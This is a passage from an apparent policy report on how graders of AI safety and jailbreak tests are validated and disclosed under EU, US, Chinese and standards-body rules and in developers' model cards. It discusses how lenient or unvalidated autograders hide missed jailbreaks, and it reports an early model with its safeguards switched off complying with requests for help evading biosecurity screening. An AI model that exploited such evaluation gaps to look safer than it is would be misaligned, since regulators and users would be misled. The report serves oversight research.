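The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not yet have any duties under it. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers and can make rules. That office might be able to ask for more detail about evaluations without a new law, but it is not required to.

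Illinois has also passed a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Huxiu, it applies to the development of models as well as their release, and its annual third-party audits are an indirect check on what developers do internally. Whether an auditor would examine grading depends on the audit criteria.

### China prescribes the grading

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider whose publicly available service could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The provider submits the assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

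The criteria for the assessment come from a technical standard. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but in practice providers have little choice because the authorities use it to judge the assessments that providers must submit.

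TC260-003 sets out the grading in unusual detail, and the national standard keeps its general approach. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers 31 listed risks, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then checks the service's responses in three ways: people review a random sample, software searches for keywords, and a classification model sorts the responses. Each method must cover at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the responses must be acceptable under each method.

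Two separate tests cover refusals. In the first, the provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the service should refuse to answer, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. In the second, the provider draws at least 300 from a bank of questions the service should answer, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of them. Using both tests limits how much a provider can gain by choosing a favorable grader. If the grader counts vague or partial answers as refusals, the service will do better on the first test but worse on the second.

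Using three kinds of grader also gives some protection. Suppose 15% of a service's responses are unacceptable. A keyword search that catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones would report an acceptable rate of 91.7%, which passes. Human graders who catch 95% of them and wrongly flag 2% of the acceptable ones would report 84.1%, which fails. Since the service has to pass every check, it would fail because of the human grading.

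But the standard doesn't require the provider to show that its human graders are accurate. If the graders caught only 60% of unacceptable responses and wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable ones, they would report 90.6% and the same service would pass. The score would not reveal their errors. TC260-003 also doesn't require providers to validate the classifier against human labels, report any grader's error rates or measure agreement between reviewers. Its rules for labeling training data are stricter. Labelers must pass an assessment before they start, and at least one reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety. A provider could voluntarily apply the same rules to the people who grade its test responses.

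### Prescribing a method and requiring its disclosure

Under the Chinese approach, the authorities know roughly how a score was produced before they read the submission, including whether the provider used people or only an autograder, how many responses it graded, and what it counted as a pass. Providers also can't choose a favourable sample size or pass mark after they see the results. Under the EU Code, each developer can choose its own method, so the AI Office has to understand that method before it can interpret the score.

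Rules that prescribe a grading method work best when the same method suits every test. People and classifiers can often recognise prohibited speech, and keyword searches can catch some of it. But a keyword search would be almost useless for deciding whether a model's virology protocol would work in a laboratory, because a sound protocol and a flawed one contain much the same words. The most serious capability tests need graders chosen for the task, and the best choice changes as models and graders improve. The EU's approach allows for this, but it also leaves developers free to choose a poor grader and describe it briefly.

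A Chinese provider told to use "a classification model" can choose any classifier and any cut-off, so two providers that follow the same rule can still report scores with very different errors. To make the scores comparable, the regulator would need to supply the classifier or require each provider to report its error rates on a common set of responses. The EU could stay flexible about grading methods and still prescribe how developers report them, for example by requiring the same four counts for every autograder.

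In the table below, "implied" means a regulator could argue that broader wording requires the item, and "on request" means a developer must supply the item only if the regulator asks.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who gives what to whom | Grader identity | Validation | Error rates | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Binding | Providers of models with systemic risk keep documentation for the AI Office | Weakly implied | Weakly implied | Weakly implied | No |
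| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office and keep further records | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named only as an example |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Binding, with fines | Providers answer the Commission's requests and give it access to models | On request | On request | On request | On request |
| California, SB 53 | Binding, with penalties | Large developers publish summaries and send others to the Office of Emergency Services | Only third-party involvement | No | No | No |
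| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish similar summaries | Only third-party involvement | No | No | No |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 and TC260-003 | Recommended, but used in compulsory registration | Providers send a security assessment to the provincial cyberspace office | Prescribes the types of grader | No | No | No |

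## What standards bodies, government institutes and auditors ask for

The law barely covers graders, so the most specific requests come from voluntary standards and guidance. Some of these cover grading in detail, but none calls for a grader's false positive and false negative rates. Auditors do not yet have to examine graders.

### STREAM

The most detailed reporting standard is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. Six of the criteria describe graders:

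| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders: sample | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Also their number and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Human graders: process | The content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | Also the number of independent graders per item, and the rule for settling disagreements |
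| Human graders: agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a reason why none is suitable and a description of the disagreements |
| Autograder: model | The base model | Also whether the evaluator fine-tuned or otherwise modified it, and how |
| Autograder: process | A brief description of the rubric, the instructions and how the autograder judged responses | Also an example prompt, with redactions if necessary, whether the evaluator took several samples, and how it combined them |
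| Autograder: validation | Whether the evaluator compared it with human experts, another autograder or nothing, and the number and qualifications of any experts | Also a measure of agreement, and whether the comparison covered all the responses or only some. If there was no validation, a brief reason is enough |

Another criterion requires the report to state who wrote the rubric or answer key and, for full credit, whether anyone checked its quality. If the developer and an outside party created the test together, the report must also describe the developer's role.

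Stating only that "GPT-4o graded the responses" would earn half a point for identifying the autograder, although Zhang's experiment showed that changing the grading prompt alone can nearly triple a model's measured harmful-response rate. Full credit takes much more detail, but the criteria do not expressly require the exact model snapshot, the dates of grading or the number of prompts the evaluator tried before choosing one.

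The criteria for human graders are stronger. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate them with an invented example of a report, in which three graders marked each answer independently, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Their scores differed on 23% of the questions. The graders discussed each of these questions for 15 minutes and either agreed on a score or dropped the question, which removed 7% of the responses.

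Dropping disputed responses can distort a result, but a reader who knows that 7% were dropped can work out the most it could have done so. Suppose graders dropped seven of 100 pass-or-fail responses, and 55 of the remaining 93 passed. The reported score would be 59%, but with the seven included it could be anywhere from 55% to 62%. If the danger threshold were 60%, the reader would know that the conclusion depends on the dropped responses.

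STREAM leaves the choice of agreement statistic to the evaluator, who could therefore earn full credit with one that cannot detect a lenient grader. In another invented example, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the autograder's. A Spearman correlation measures only how similarly two graders rank the responses. If experts score four responses 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an autograder scores them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1. But with a pass mark of 5, the experts pass two responses and the autograder passes three.

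A lenient grader lowers kappa, but kappa doesn't show which way the errors go. In the AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI's grader missed 58 of the jailbreaks that people had identified and raised 8 false alarms. The published counts give a kappa of 0.77. With those two numbers swapped, kappa would have been 0.78. Missed jailbreaks make models look safer than they are, while false alarms make them look more dangerous, yet the two graders would look almost the same in a report that gave only kappa. This is the main gap in STREAM's grading criteria, and an evaluator with the data to calculate kappa could fill it by reporting the numbers of true and false positives and negatives.

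Under the validation criterion, a developer that did not validate its grader can score higher than one that did more to check it. A developer that writes, "We did not validate the autograder because we could not find enough virologists in time," would earn a full point. One that has two virologists check 100 responses and describes their qualifications, but gives no measure of agreement, would earn half a point.

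This is because McCaslin and colleagues set out to assess how well developers report their evaluations, not how good the evaluations are, and did not want to require much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. Disclosing that nobody checked the grader helps readers, who might otherwise assume someone had. But if a regulator made STREAM compulsory without changing this criterion, developers could still leave their graders unvalidated as long as they explained why.

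Two other rules make STREAM more practical for assessors. The required information has to appear in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that a benchmark's designers published elsewhere. Developers can also leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they share those details with an independent party that provides an attestation.

Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think it could be extended fairly easily to other subjects, such as cybersecurity, but they warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming or for uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. A developer could therefore follow STREAM closely without disclosing how it graded its jailbreak tests.

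### The international network's guidance

The *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers how to grade as well as how to report grading. It is mainly for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests. The network tells them to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, and to validate any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading.

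It also advises evaluators to check a grader for bias, and to consider using several judges or rubrics and calculating how far they agree. It suggests techniques for making results more reliable, including prediction-powered inference.

The guidance also says that evaluators may need to refine a grading rubric after seeing early responses, and should then record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should adjust any part of their procedure using data that is separate from the data for the final result. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation. This advice is mainly about prompts for the tested model, but it applies equally well to grading prompts.

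An evaluator could follow all of this guidance and still have a poorly tested grader, because it doesn't specify how many responses people should label, how many labellers should see each one, or how much agreement is enough. It also asks for a representative sample, which will contain few unsafe responses if they are rare. An evaluator could truthfully report validating the grader on such a sample while knowing almost nothing about how often it misses unsafe responses.

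The network excludes safeguard tests, tests of AI agents, expert assessments, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. Its advice on grading applies mainly to capability tests with fully automated scoring. That advice would not cover OpenAI's misgraded jailbreak test in the joint evaluation with Anthropic, even though validating the autograder on each company's models would probably have exposed the problem.

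UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this as the network's first guidance document and says that members will next focus particularly on agents. Grading agents could be harder, because a grader may have to judge a long series of actions as well as a final answer.

### Canada's advice on what to publish

In February 2026, the AAIMES Network's open questions still included what information evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be, according to UK AISI. Canada's AI safety institute addressed the first question in a post on disclosure that the network published. The post's general rule is to be as transparent as possible, in proportion to the system's potential impact and risk.

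The post recommends that evaluators identify the grader and report how extensively people audited automated scores, because a language model that counts refusals may make systematic mistakes that push the result in one direction. Human spot-checks can find and correct such mistakes, and readers who know how extensive the checks were can judge how much uncertainty remains. But a statement such as "staff reviewed 5% of the verdicts" would give the extent of the audit without its result, and the post does not recommend reporting how many errors the reviewers found.

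The guidance calls for confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That interval shows how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. It would be the same even if the judge had misgraded ten of the answers. A developer could therefore follow this advice and still leave out any uncertainty from grading.

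The Canadian institute's guidance on confidentiality is more helpful. It says evaluators should keep hazardous questions and jailbreak methods from the public but still describe how they created and validated the dataset. The same approach could work for a grader. A rubric for a weapons test might list the steps that make a protocol work, so the evaluator would have reason to show it only to a government institute, but could still publish the grader's error counts.

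The post also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any interest they have in the result. If an evaluator grades a company's model with another model from the same company, the evaluator should arguably disclose that too.

### NIST's draft AI 800-2

The American guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, is older than the network's. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks. The network's guidance builds on it and refers evaluators to it for more detail on scoring. NIST also hosted the December 2025 meeting at which the network's members reached a preliminary consensus, and has said that this consensus reflected many of its own efforts (NIST, 2026). The two documents are therefore not independent evidence that experts agree on how to grade.

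The NIST draft's three parts cover choosing an evaluation, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes some of its reporting recommendations. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators should consider giving results for individual test items as well as overall scores. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims.

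Transcripts and item-level results would be more useful for checking a grader than most descriptions of it, because outsiders could regrade the responses. But the word "consider" leaves the evaluator to decide whether to share them.

Another reason to release transcripts, according to researchers at Princeton, is that they can reveal rule violations that final scores do not show. The researchers used a language model to check records of AI agents doing customer-service tasks, and the most common violations it found were wrong charges and refunds. This model is itself an autograder and needs validation like any other.

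They also found that grading errors can distort some measures more than others. Suppose an agent says it is 95% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 95 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If a faulty answer key marks ten of the correct answers wrong, the agent's measured accuracy falls to 85%, which may not change its rank, but it now looks overconfident by ten percentage points. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. They asked NIST to warn evaluators about this in its advice on debugging.

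The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, used NIST's draft guidance to test whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, reports two problems with grading. The judge model's provider might retire it, which would break the evaluation, so NFHA wants evaluators to have a written plan for replacing a judge. Automated scoring also missed invented content and faults in the prompt templates, which staff found only by reading the raw data.

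The letter gives no figures for either problem, but both are consistent with other evidence. The study of judge version changes showed that a new version of the same model can alter most of a pipeline's selections. A replacement plan should therefore include running the old and new judges on the same responses while both are available, because afterwards nobody can tell how much of a change in scores came from the judge.

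NIST does not appear to have finished the document. The network was still citing the initial draft in July, and NIST's news list for the centre responsible showed no final version in early December. By then the centre had moved on to other drafts, including SP 2400-801 on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with or without an AI model and someone grades their work, so that guidance could deal with human graders more directly than AI 800-2 does. NIST (2026) has also consulted on AI 200-2, a broader framework for AI testing, and comments closed in October.

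### What a testing laboratory would have to do

Laboratories in other fields have long had to show that their methods work. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for organisations that test or calibrate things, from drinking water to steel. Accreditation bodies use it to decide whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. It was not written with language models in mind, but its 2017 edition contains most of what a regulator might want to know about a grader. A laboratory must:

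- validate the methods it develops itself, as thoroughly as their intended use requires
- work out how any change to a validated method affects it, and validate it again if necessary
- evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements
- compare its results with other laboratories' where it can
- state the rule it used to allow for uncertainty when it reports that something meets a limit

An autograder that an evaluator builds for its own test would count as a laboratory-developed method. The evaluator would have to show how accurately the autograder grades that test, and check again after changing its prompt or replacing its model. Comparison between laboratories would resemble cross-grading.

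The last requirement would be especially useful for danger thresholds. Suppose a model scores 55% against a limit of 60%, and grading errors and the choice of questions together give an interval of 47% to 63%. The model counts as below the limit if the laboratory compares only 55% with 60%, but not if the laboratory requires the whole interval to be under 60%. Either rule can be defensible, but readers need to know which one the laboratory used, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to choose a rule and document it.

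The comparison with chemistry is limited because a laboratory that measures lead in water can buy a sample with a known lead content, while an AI evaluator usually has only human labels. The people who provide those labels may agree little with one another, as the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues show. ISO/IEC 17025 also allows a laboratory to estimate uncertainty from experience when the method rules out a rigorous calculation. An evaluator could use this provision to avoid labelling enough responses, and an assessor without expertise in AI might accept the resulting estimate.

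A laboratory shows its validation records to its accreditation body but doesn't have to include them in its test reports. The reports must state a result's uncertainty in some cases, including when it affects whether the result meets a limit. For a safety score close to a threshold, this requirement would give a regulator more information than most of the AI guidance would. However, no law covered here requires developers or their outside evaluators to seek accreditation.

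### ISO/IEC 42001 and the work on AI testing

ISO/IEC 42001 is better known in the AI industry but has less to do with grading. Published in 2023, it sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI work. An outside body can certify that a company meets these requirements. Among other things, the company must decide what to monitor and measure, choose methods that give valid results, and define how it will verify and validate its AI systems.

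A certification auditor could reasonably use these requirements to ask about an autograder. If the company answers that an engineer compares the autograder with human labels every three months, the auditor could ask for the records. But the standard doesn't mention graders or set a minimum accuracy, and auditors check only a sample of a company's activities. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for a chatbot product might not cover the team that tests for weapons capabilities. A regulator therefore can't tell from ISO/IEC 42001 certification alone how a company produced a safety score.

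Standards on AI testing could fill this gap. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has been developing a series of them, ISO/IEC 42119. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, a preliminary text intended to speed up the work of standards bodies. The draft is meant to be an overall framework that fits with current and future ISO/IEC testing standards. Because it has to suit many kinds of AI system, it may well be too general to specify how many responses an evaluator should label, and a narrower standard on automated grading would be more useful for this purpose. The narrower standard would also have some influence in California, where large developers already have to explain how they use such standards.

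### Who counts as a qualified evaluator in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice relies on independent external evaluators for some risk assessments, so the AI Office is developing a scoring system to judge whether an evaluator is competent and independent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented its proposal on 15 July 2026 at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The Office wants evaluators to have expertise in the subject of the test and the skills to evaluate systemic risk. They must also be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

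The experts welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response in October as its current view, which may change. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had stated that the workshop would not cover the separate requirements for experts whom the Commission appoints to run its own evaluations.

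Qualified evaluators are more likely to grade well, but their qualifications do not guarantee it. The UK institute is among the most experienced evaluators in the world, yet its autograder passed petunia instructions that experts would have failed. The institute discovered this by having experts check a sample. Readers would learn more about an evaluator's results from a scoring system that gave credit for such checks than from one that counted doctorates and past projects.

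Independence is also harder to establish for grading than for ownership, because an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer might still use the developer's rubric, or the developer's model as a judge. The AI Office could count either as "operational influence" if it reads the term broadly. Under a narrow reading, an evaluator could qualify as fully independent even though the developer had decided what counts as unsafe.

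### The White House Accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

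The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may settle the scope of the first audits before anyone knows what the standards contain. A developer could write a check of its graders into the contract now, or wait to see whether the standards require one.

Even then, whether the standards covered grading would depend on what they meant by "internal controls". In financial auditing, the term means the procedures a company uses to keep its records reliable and its staff within the rules. Grading safety tests would fit that definition, since a faulty grader makes the company's safety records unreliable. But the standards could also focus on cybersecurity, access to models or who approves a release, and never mention evaluations.

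An audit of controls may also not test the grader's accuracy. Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to review 50 of an autograder's verdicts before each release, and the auditor confirms that they did. That would show that the developer followed its policy, but all 50 verdicts might have concerned obvious refusals. To find out whether the autograder misses dangerous responses, the auditor would have to check how staff chose the verdicts or have qualified people label a new sample of responses.

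As of early December 2026, no law, standard or agreement covered here expressly requires an auditor to do this. It is unclear whether the annual audits under Illinois's new law will cover grading. An assessor for ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation would have to examine how a laboratory validated its methods, but this would apply to an autograded test only if an AI evaluator had applied for accreditation and included the test in its application.

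## What developers' model cards disclose about grading

Model cards show how much developers disclose about grading when little compels them to. They are weaker evidence of what regulators know, since regulators may have received more information than the cards contain.

### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues assessed three model cards against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They applied 23 of STREAM's criteria to each chemical or biological benchmark and the other five to each card as a whole. For most benchmarks, two analysts worked separately, noting the passages relevant to each criterion and marking the criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst made the first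 assessment of the Gemini card, because time was short.

At least one card partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, and eight of these were fully met. But this takes the best example of each criterion from any benchmark in any card. Individual benchmarks did much worse:

| Card | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
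| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported benchmark | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported benchmarks | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The denominators vary because some criteria do not apply to every benchmark. The totals also cover much more than grading, including human baselines and the number of test questions, so a developer could score fairly well without describing its grader.

Some other omissions also make grading harder to judge. For example, the Opus 4 card reports a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but doesn't include a sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the answers should be facts or plans. Marking a plan takes much more discretion than marking a fact, so readers also can't tell how much the score depends on the grader.

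In the o3 card, OpenAI handles a similar problem well by explaining that it changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Readers can therefore tell that the scores no longer come from matching a chosen option with an answer key.

The developers also omitted different information. All three reported results on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores.

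The comparison is itself a grading exercise, and Reed and colleagues describe most of it to STREAM's standard. They name the graders, explain the process and give the rule for settling disputes. However, the main text gives no figure for how often the two analysts agreed. All three authors helped write STREAM. They warn that reasonable people could apply the same rubric differently.

Before finalising the marks, Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a summary and invited objections. A company has more reason to challenge a mark that is too low than one that is too high, so this step may have raised the totals slightly. The choice of cards certainly favoured high totals, because they picked three of the most detailed cards available, and some other companies had published too little to compare. The developers also wrote these cards before STREAM existed, so the results describe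 the better reporting of early 2025, done without a common checklist.

### Refusal and jailbreak tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a set of tests that uses difficult conversations modelled on real ones and measures the share of responses that OpenAI's policies do not disallow. This gives readers a rough idea of the rubric. But the section on these tests mentions "graders" without specifying whether they are people or models, and it includes no validation results, error rates or agreement figures.

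The model card doesn't give the number of graded responses either, although readers can partly work it out from the scores. The seven models' gore scores range from 0.585 to 0.877, and the smallest number of responses that could produce all seven is 65. If there were 65, GPT-5.5 failed 13, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27. Six responses wrongly marked as failures would then explain the entire drop from GPT-5.5's 0.800 to Sol's 0.708, but Luna's score would be much harder to attribute to grading errors. The extremism scores fit a set of 53 responses, in which one grading error would change a score by almost two percentage points.

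OpenAI warns readers not to compare these scores with those in older cards, because "policies, graders, datasets, and other measurement details evolve over time". It gives new scores for earlier models in the same table, which are a good substitute for the old ones. But it doesn't explain in the warning what changed in the graders, so a reader who finds a different GPT-5.5 score in an older card can't tell how much of the difference comes from the grader and how much from an update to the model.

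In a second test described in the same card, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final responses to real ChatGPT conversations, and software then labelled those responses. OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 per 100,000 responses "would be graded as violating" its harassment policy. This careful wording limits the forecast to the grader's decisions rather than the model's actual behavior.

At such low rates, a grader that wrongly flagged 8.6 of every 100,000 harmless responses could produce the whole forecast by itself. To show with 95% confidence that the grader's false positive rate is lower than that, people would have to check about 35,000 harmless responses and find no false flags. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be "limited in their precision especially for low prevalence behaviors", but gives no error rate.

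False positives can also distort the comparison between models. OpenAI forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 50 to 70 responses in 100,000. If 20 of the responses counted for each model were false positives, the true rise would be from 30 to 50, or 67%. OpenAI tested whether such changes could be due to chance, but such a test does not account for a grader's mistakes.

As one check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's actual use. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, which is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use. The comparison does not validate the grader, however. If the same grader labelled both sets of responses, its mistakes would appear in both, and the rates could match closely even if many labels were wrong.

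Developers sometimes disclose grading errors without saying how many there were. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the model's faster version did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, and explained that "some of the errors are due to grader issues". This is more candid than publishing the score alone, but readers still cannot correct the score, because "some" could mean a few errors or most of them.

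The design of that test may have increased the effect of the grader's mistakes on scores. OpenAI had removed the examples on which all its models were consistently safe, because they no longer distinguished between models. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 30 of a test's 1,000 prompts, and the grader flags all 30 but also wrongly flags 20 safe responses. The model scores 95% when it should score 97%. If the developer then removes 800 prompts that never produced a flag, the model scores 75% when it should score 85%. The same 20 mistakes now lower the score by ten percentage points instead of two.

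In its model card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as "deliberately conservative", which indicates which way the grading leans but not how often it is wrong. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Those safeguards include classifiers that block requests in the live product, so a false positive there is a harmless request that a user could not complete. The rate of these false positives does not measure how often the grader in a safety test was wrong. A regulator that asked only for "the classifier's false positive rate" could receive the safeguards' rate instead of the grader's.

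In the same card, Anthropic says it hires workers through data platforms for tasks including safety evaluation. This statement does not identify who graded any particular test. A reader would need to know which workers graded which responses and what training they had.

### Open-ended capability tests

Developers tend to describe human experts more fully than autograders. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained who rated the model's help with biological and chemical weapons and what the highest and lowest ratings meant. The table compares this with the two GPT-5.6 tests. The GPT-5.6 entries cover only the sections where OpenAI reports each result.

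| Test | Grader named | Rubric | Validation | Error rates | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, difficult conversations | No, only "graders" | Refers to OpenAI's policies | None given | None given | None given |
| GPT-5.6, simulated ChatGPT use | No, only automatic labelling | Refers to OpenAI's policies | Of the simulation, not the labels | A warning without figures | None given |
| Mythos 5.1, expert ratings | Yes, specialists in biological and chemical defence | A scale from 0 to 4 | Does not apply, as experts graded | Does not apply, as experts graded | Cannot be calculated, as each specialist rated a different scenario |

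The last entry describes its grader well but leaves an important question open. Anthropic could have answered it by asking two specialists to rate each scenario.

Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports another exercise with experts. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

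Graders give a feasibility score to a report they have read, but they estimate the number of days for work that nobody did, so the number of days is much harder to check. It would help to know how far the individual estimates differed. An average of 15 days is fairly informative if the graders answered 14, 15 and 16, but much less so if they answered 3, 12 and 30. The rise from 8.4 days could reflect different submissions or graders as well as a more capable model.

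The participants' opinions also suggest that the model helped. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 thought so in the other scenario. But they had just used the model and were judging its value to themselves, so their opinions are not an independent check on the graders.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the next biological danger threshold, but wants to know what higher number would have reached it. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in 2025, when none of the three cards they reviewed specified concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. How readers should interpret grading errors depends on this missing information. If a feasibility score of 4 would trigger the threshold, a slightly harsh grader could decide the outcome, but if it takes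 an 8, even a poor grader would probably be adequate.

Some of the newer tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, depend less on graders. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of several of these tests. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a hypothesis. The experiment supplies the answer, so no grader has to assess the quality of an essay. Someone must still decide whether an ambiguous result supported the hypothesis, and a single doubtful case is almost 5% of the collection.

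In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. This separation is good practice because a mistake about novelty cannot change the accuracy score. But OpenAI is looking for methods that are both accurate and highly novel, so the conclusion still depends on the novelty grader.

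The description that Turner quotes does not identify who or what graded novelty. The grader's identity is especially important because language models may be bad at this task. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, Anthropic found that its model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A language model used as a judge could make the same mistake, which would make the tested model look more creative, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. Human experts might avoid this error, but they could disagree about what counts as novel.

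Grading details matter most when scores change only slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for OpenAI's "High" biological threshold and slightly better on those for the more serious "Critical" one. OpenAI placed the model at High. A reader can't tell whether such small changes came from the model without knowing whether the graders stayed the same.

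### Scores from other developers and outside testers

Model cards often compare a new model with other developers' models, whose scores may come from different graders. Anthropic states that its figures for those models generally come from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. This general disclosure is helpful, but to interpret a particular comparison, readers also need to know which figures Anthropic produced and whether the graders matched.

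Outside testers can avoid this problem by testing every model the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for models from many developers and explains its method. In its test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, a single attack had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra.

The gap between the two models' attack success rates is large enough that fairly serious grading errors would not eliminate it. For the models to be equally safe, the grader would have to miss about three quarters of the successful attacks on Astra while catching all those on Gemini, or wrongly flag more than 4% of Gemini's safe responses and none of Astra's. Either is possible if one model's style causes grading errors, but ordinary variation in strictness would be much too small to have this effect. The true size of the gap is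 less certain. If the grader missed half of all successful attacks on both models, the real rates would be 11.4% for Gemini and 2.8% for Astra.

### Gaps in the wider record

Documentation is also poor outside safety tests. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

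Where developers and outsiders had reported comparable results, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and developers' records contained none. This suggests that developers do not report more fully just because they know their own tests better. However, the database's fields are optional, so some of the missing settings may be in the original model cards. The figures also do not measure how accurate the graders were.

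### Missing from the card, or missing altogether

Some details are published outside the model card. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, put its methods, limitations and full results in a separate technical report. Its summary of the findings, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), says that an early version of the model, with the outer layer of biological safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI and then received an updated version that refused every request.

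Grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large change, particularly since refusals are usually easy to recognise. But a short timetable can limit validation. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. The updated versions arrived on 6 November, a week before the final report was due. An evaluator can rerun an autograder in a week, but would struggle to recruit experts and have them label a large sample of the new responses. If SecureBio had already validated its grader on earlier models, it could at least have reported those results and their date.

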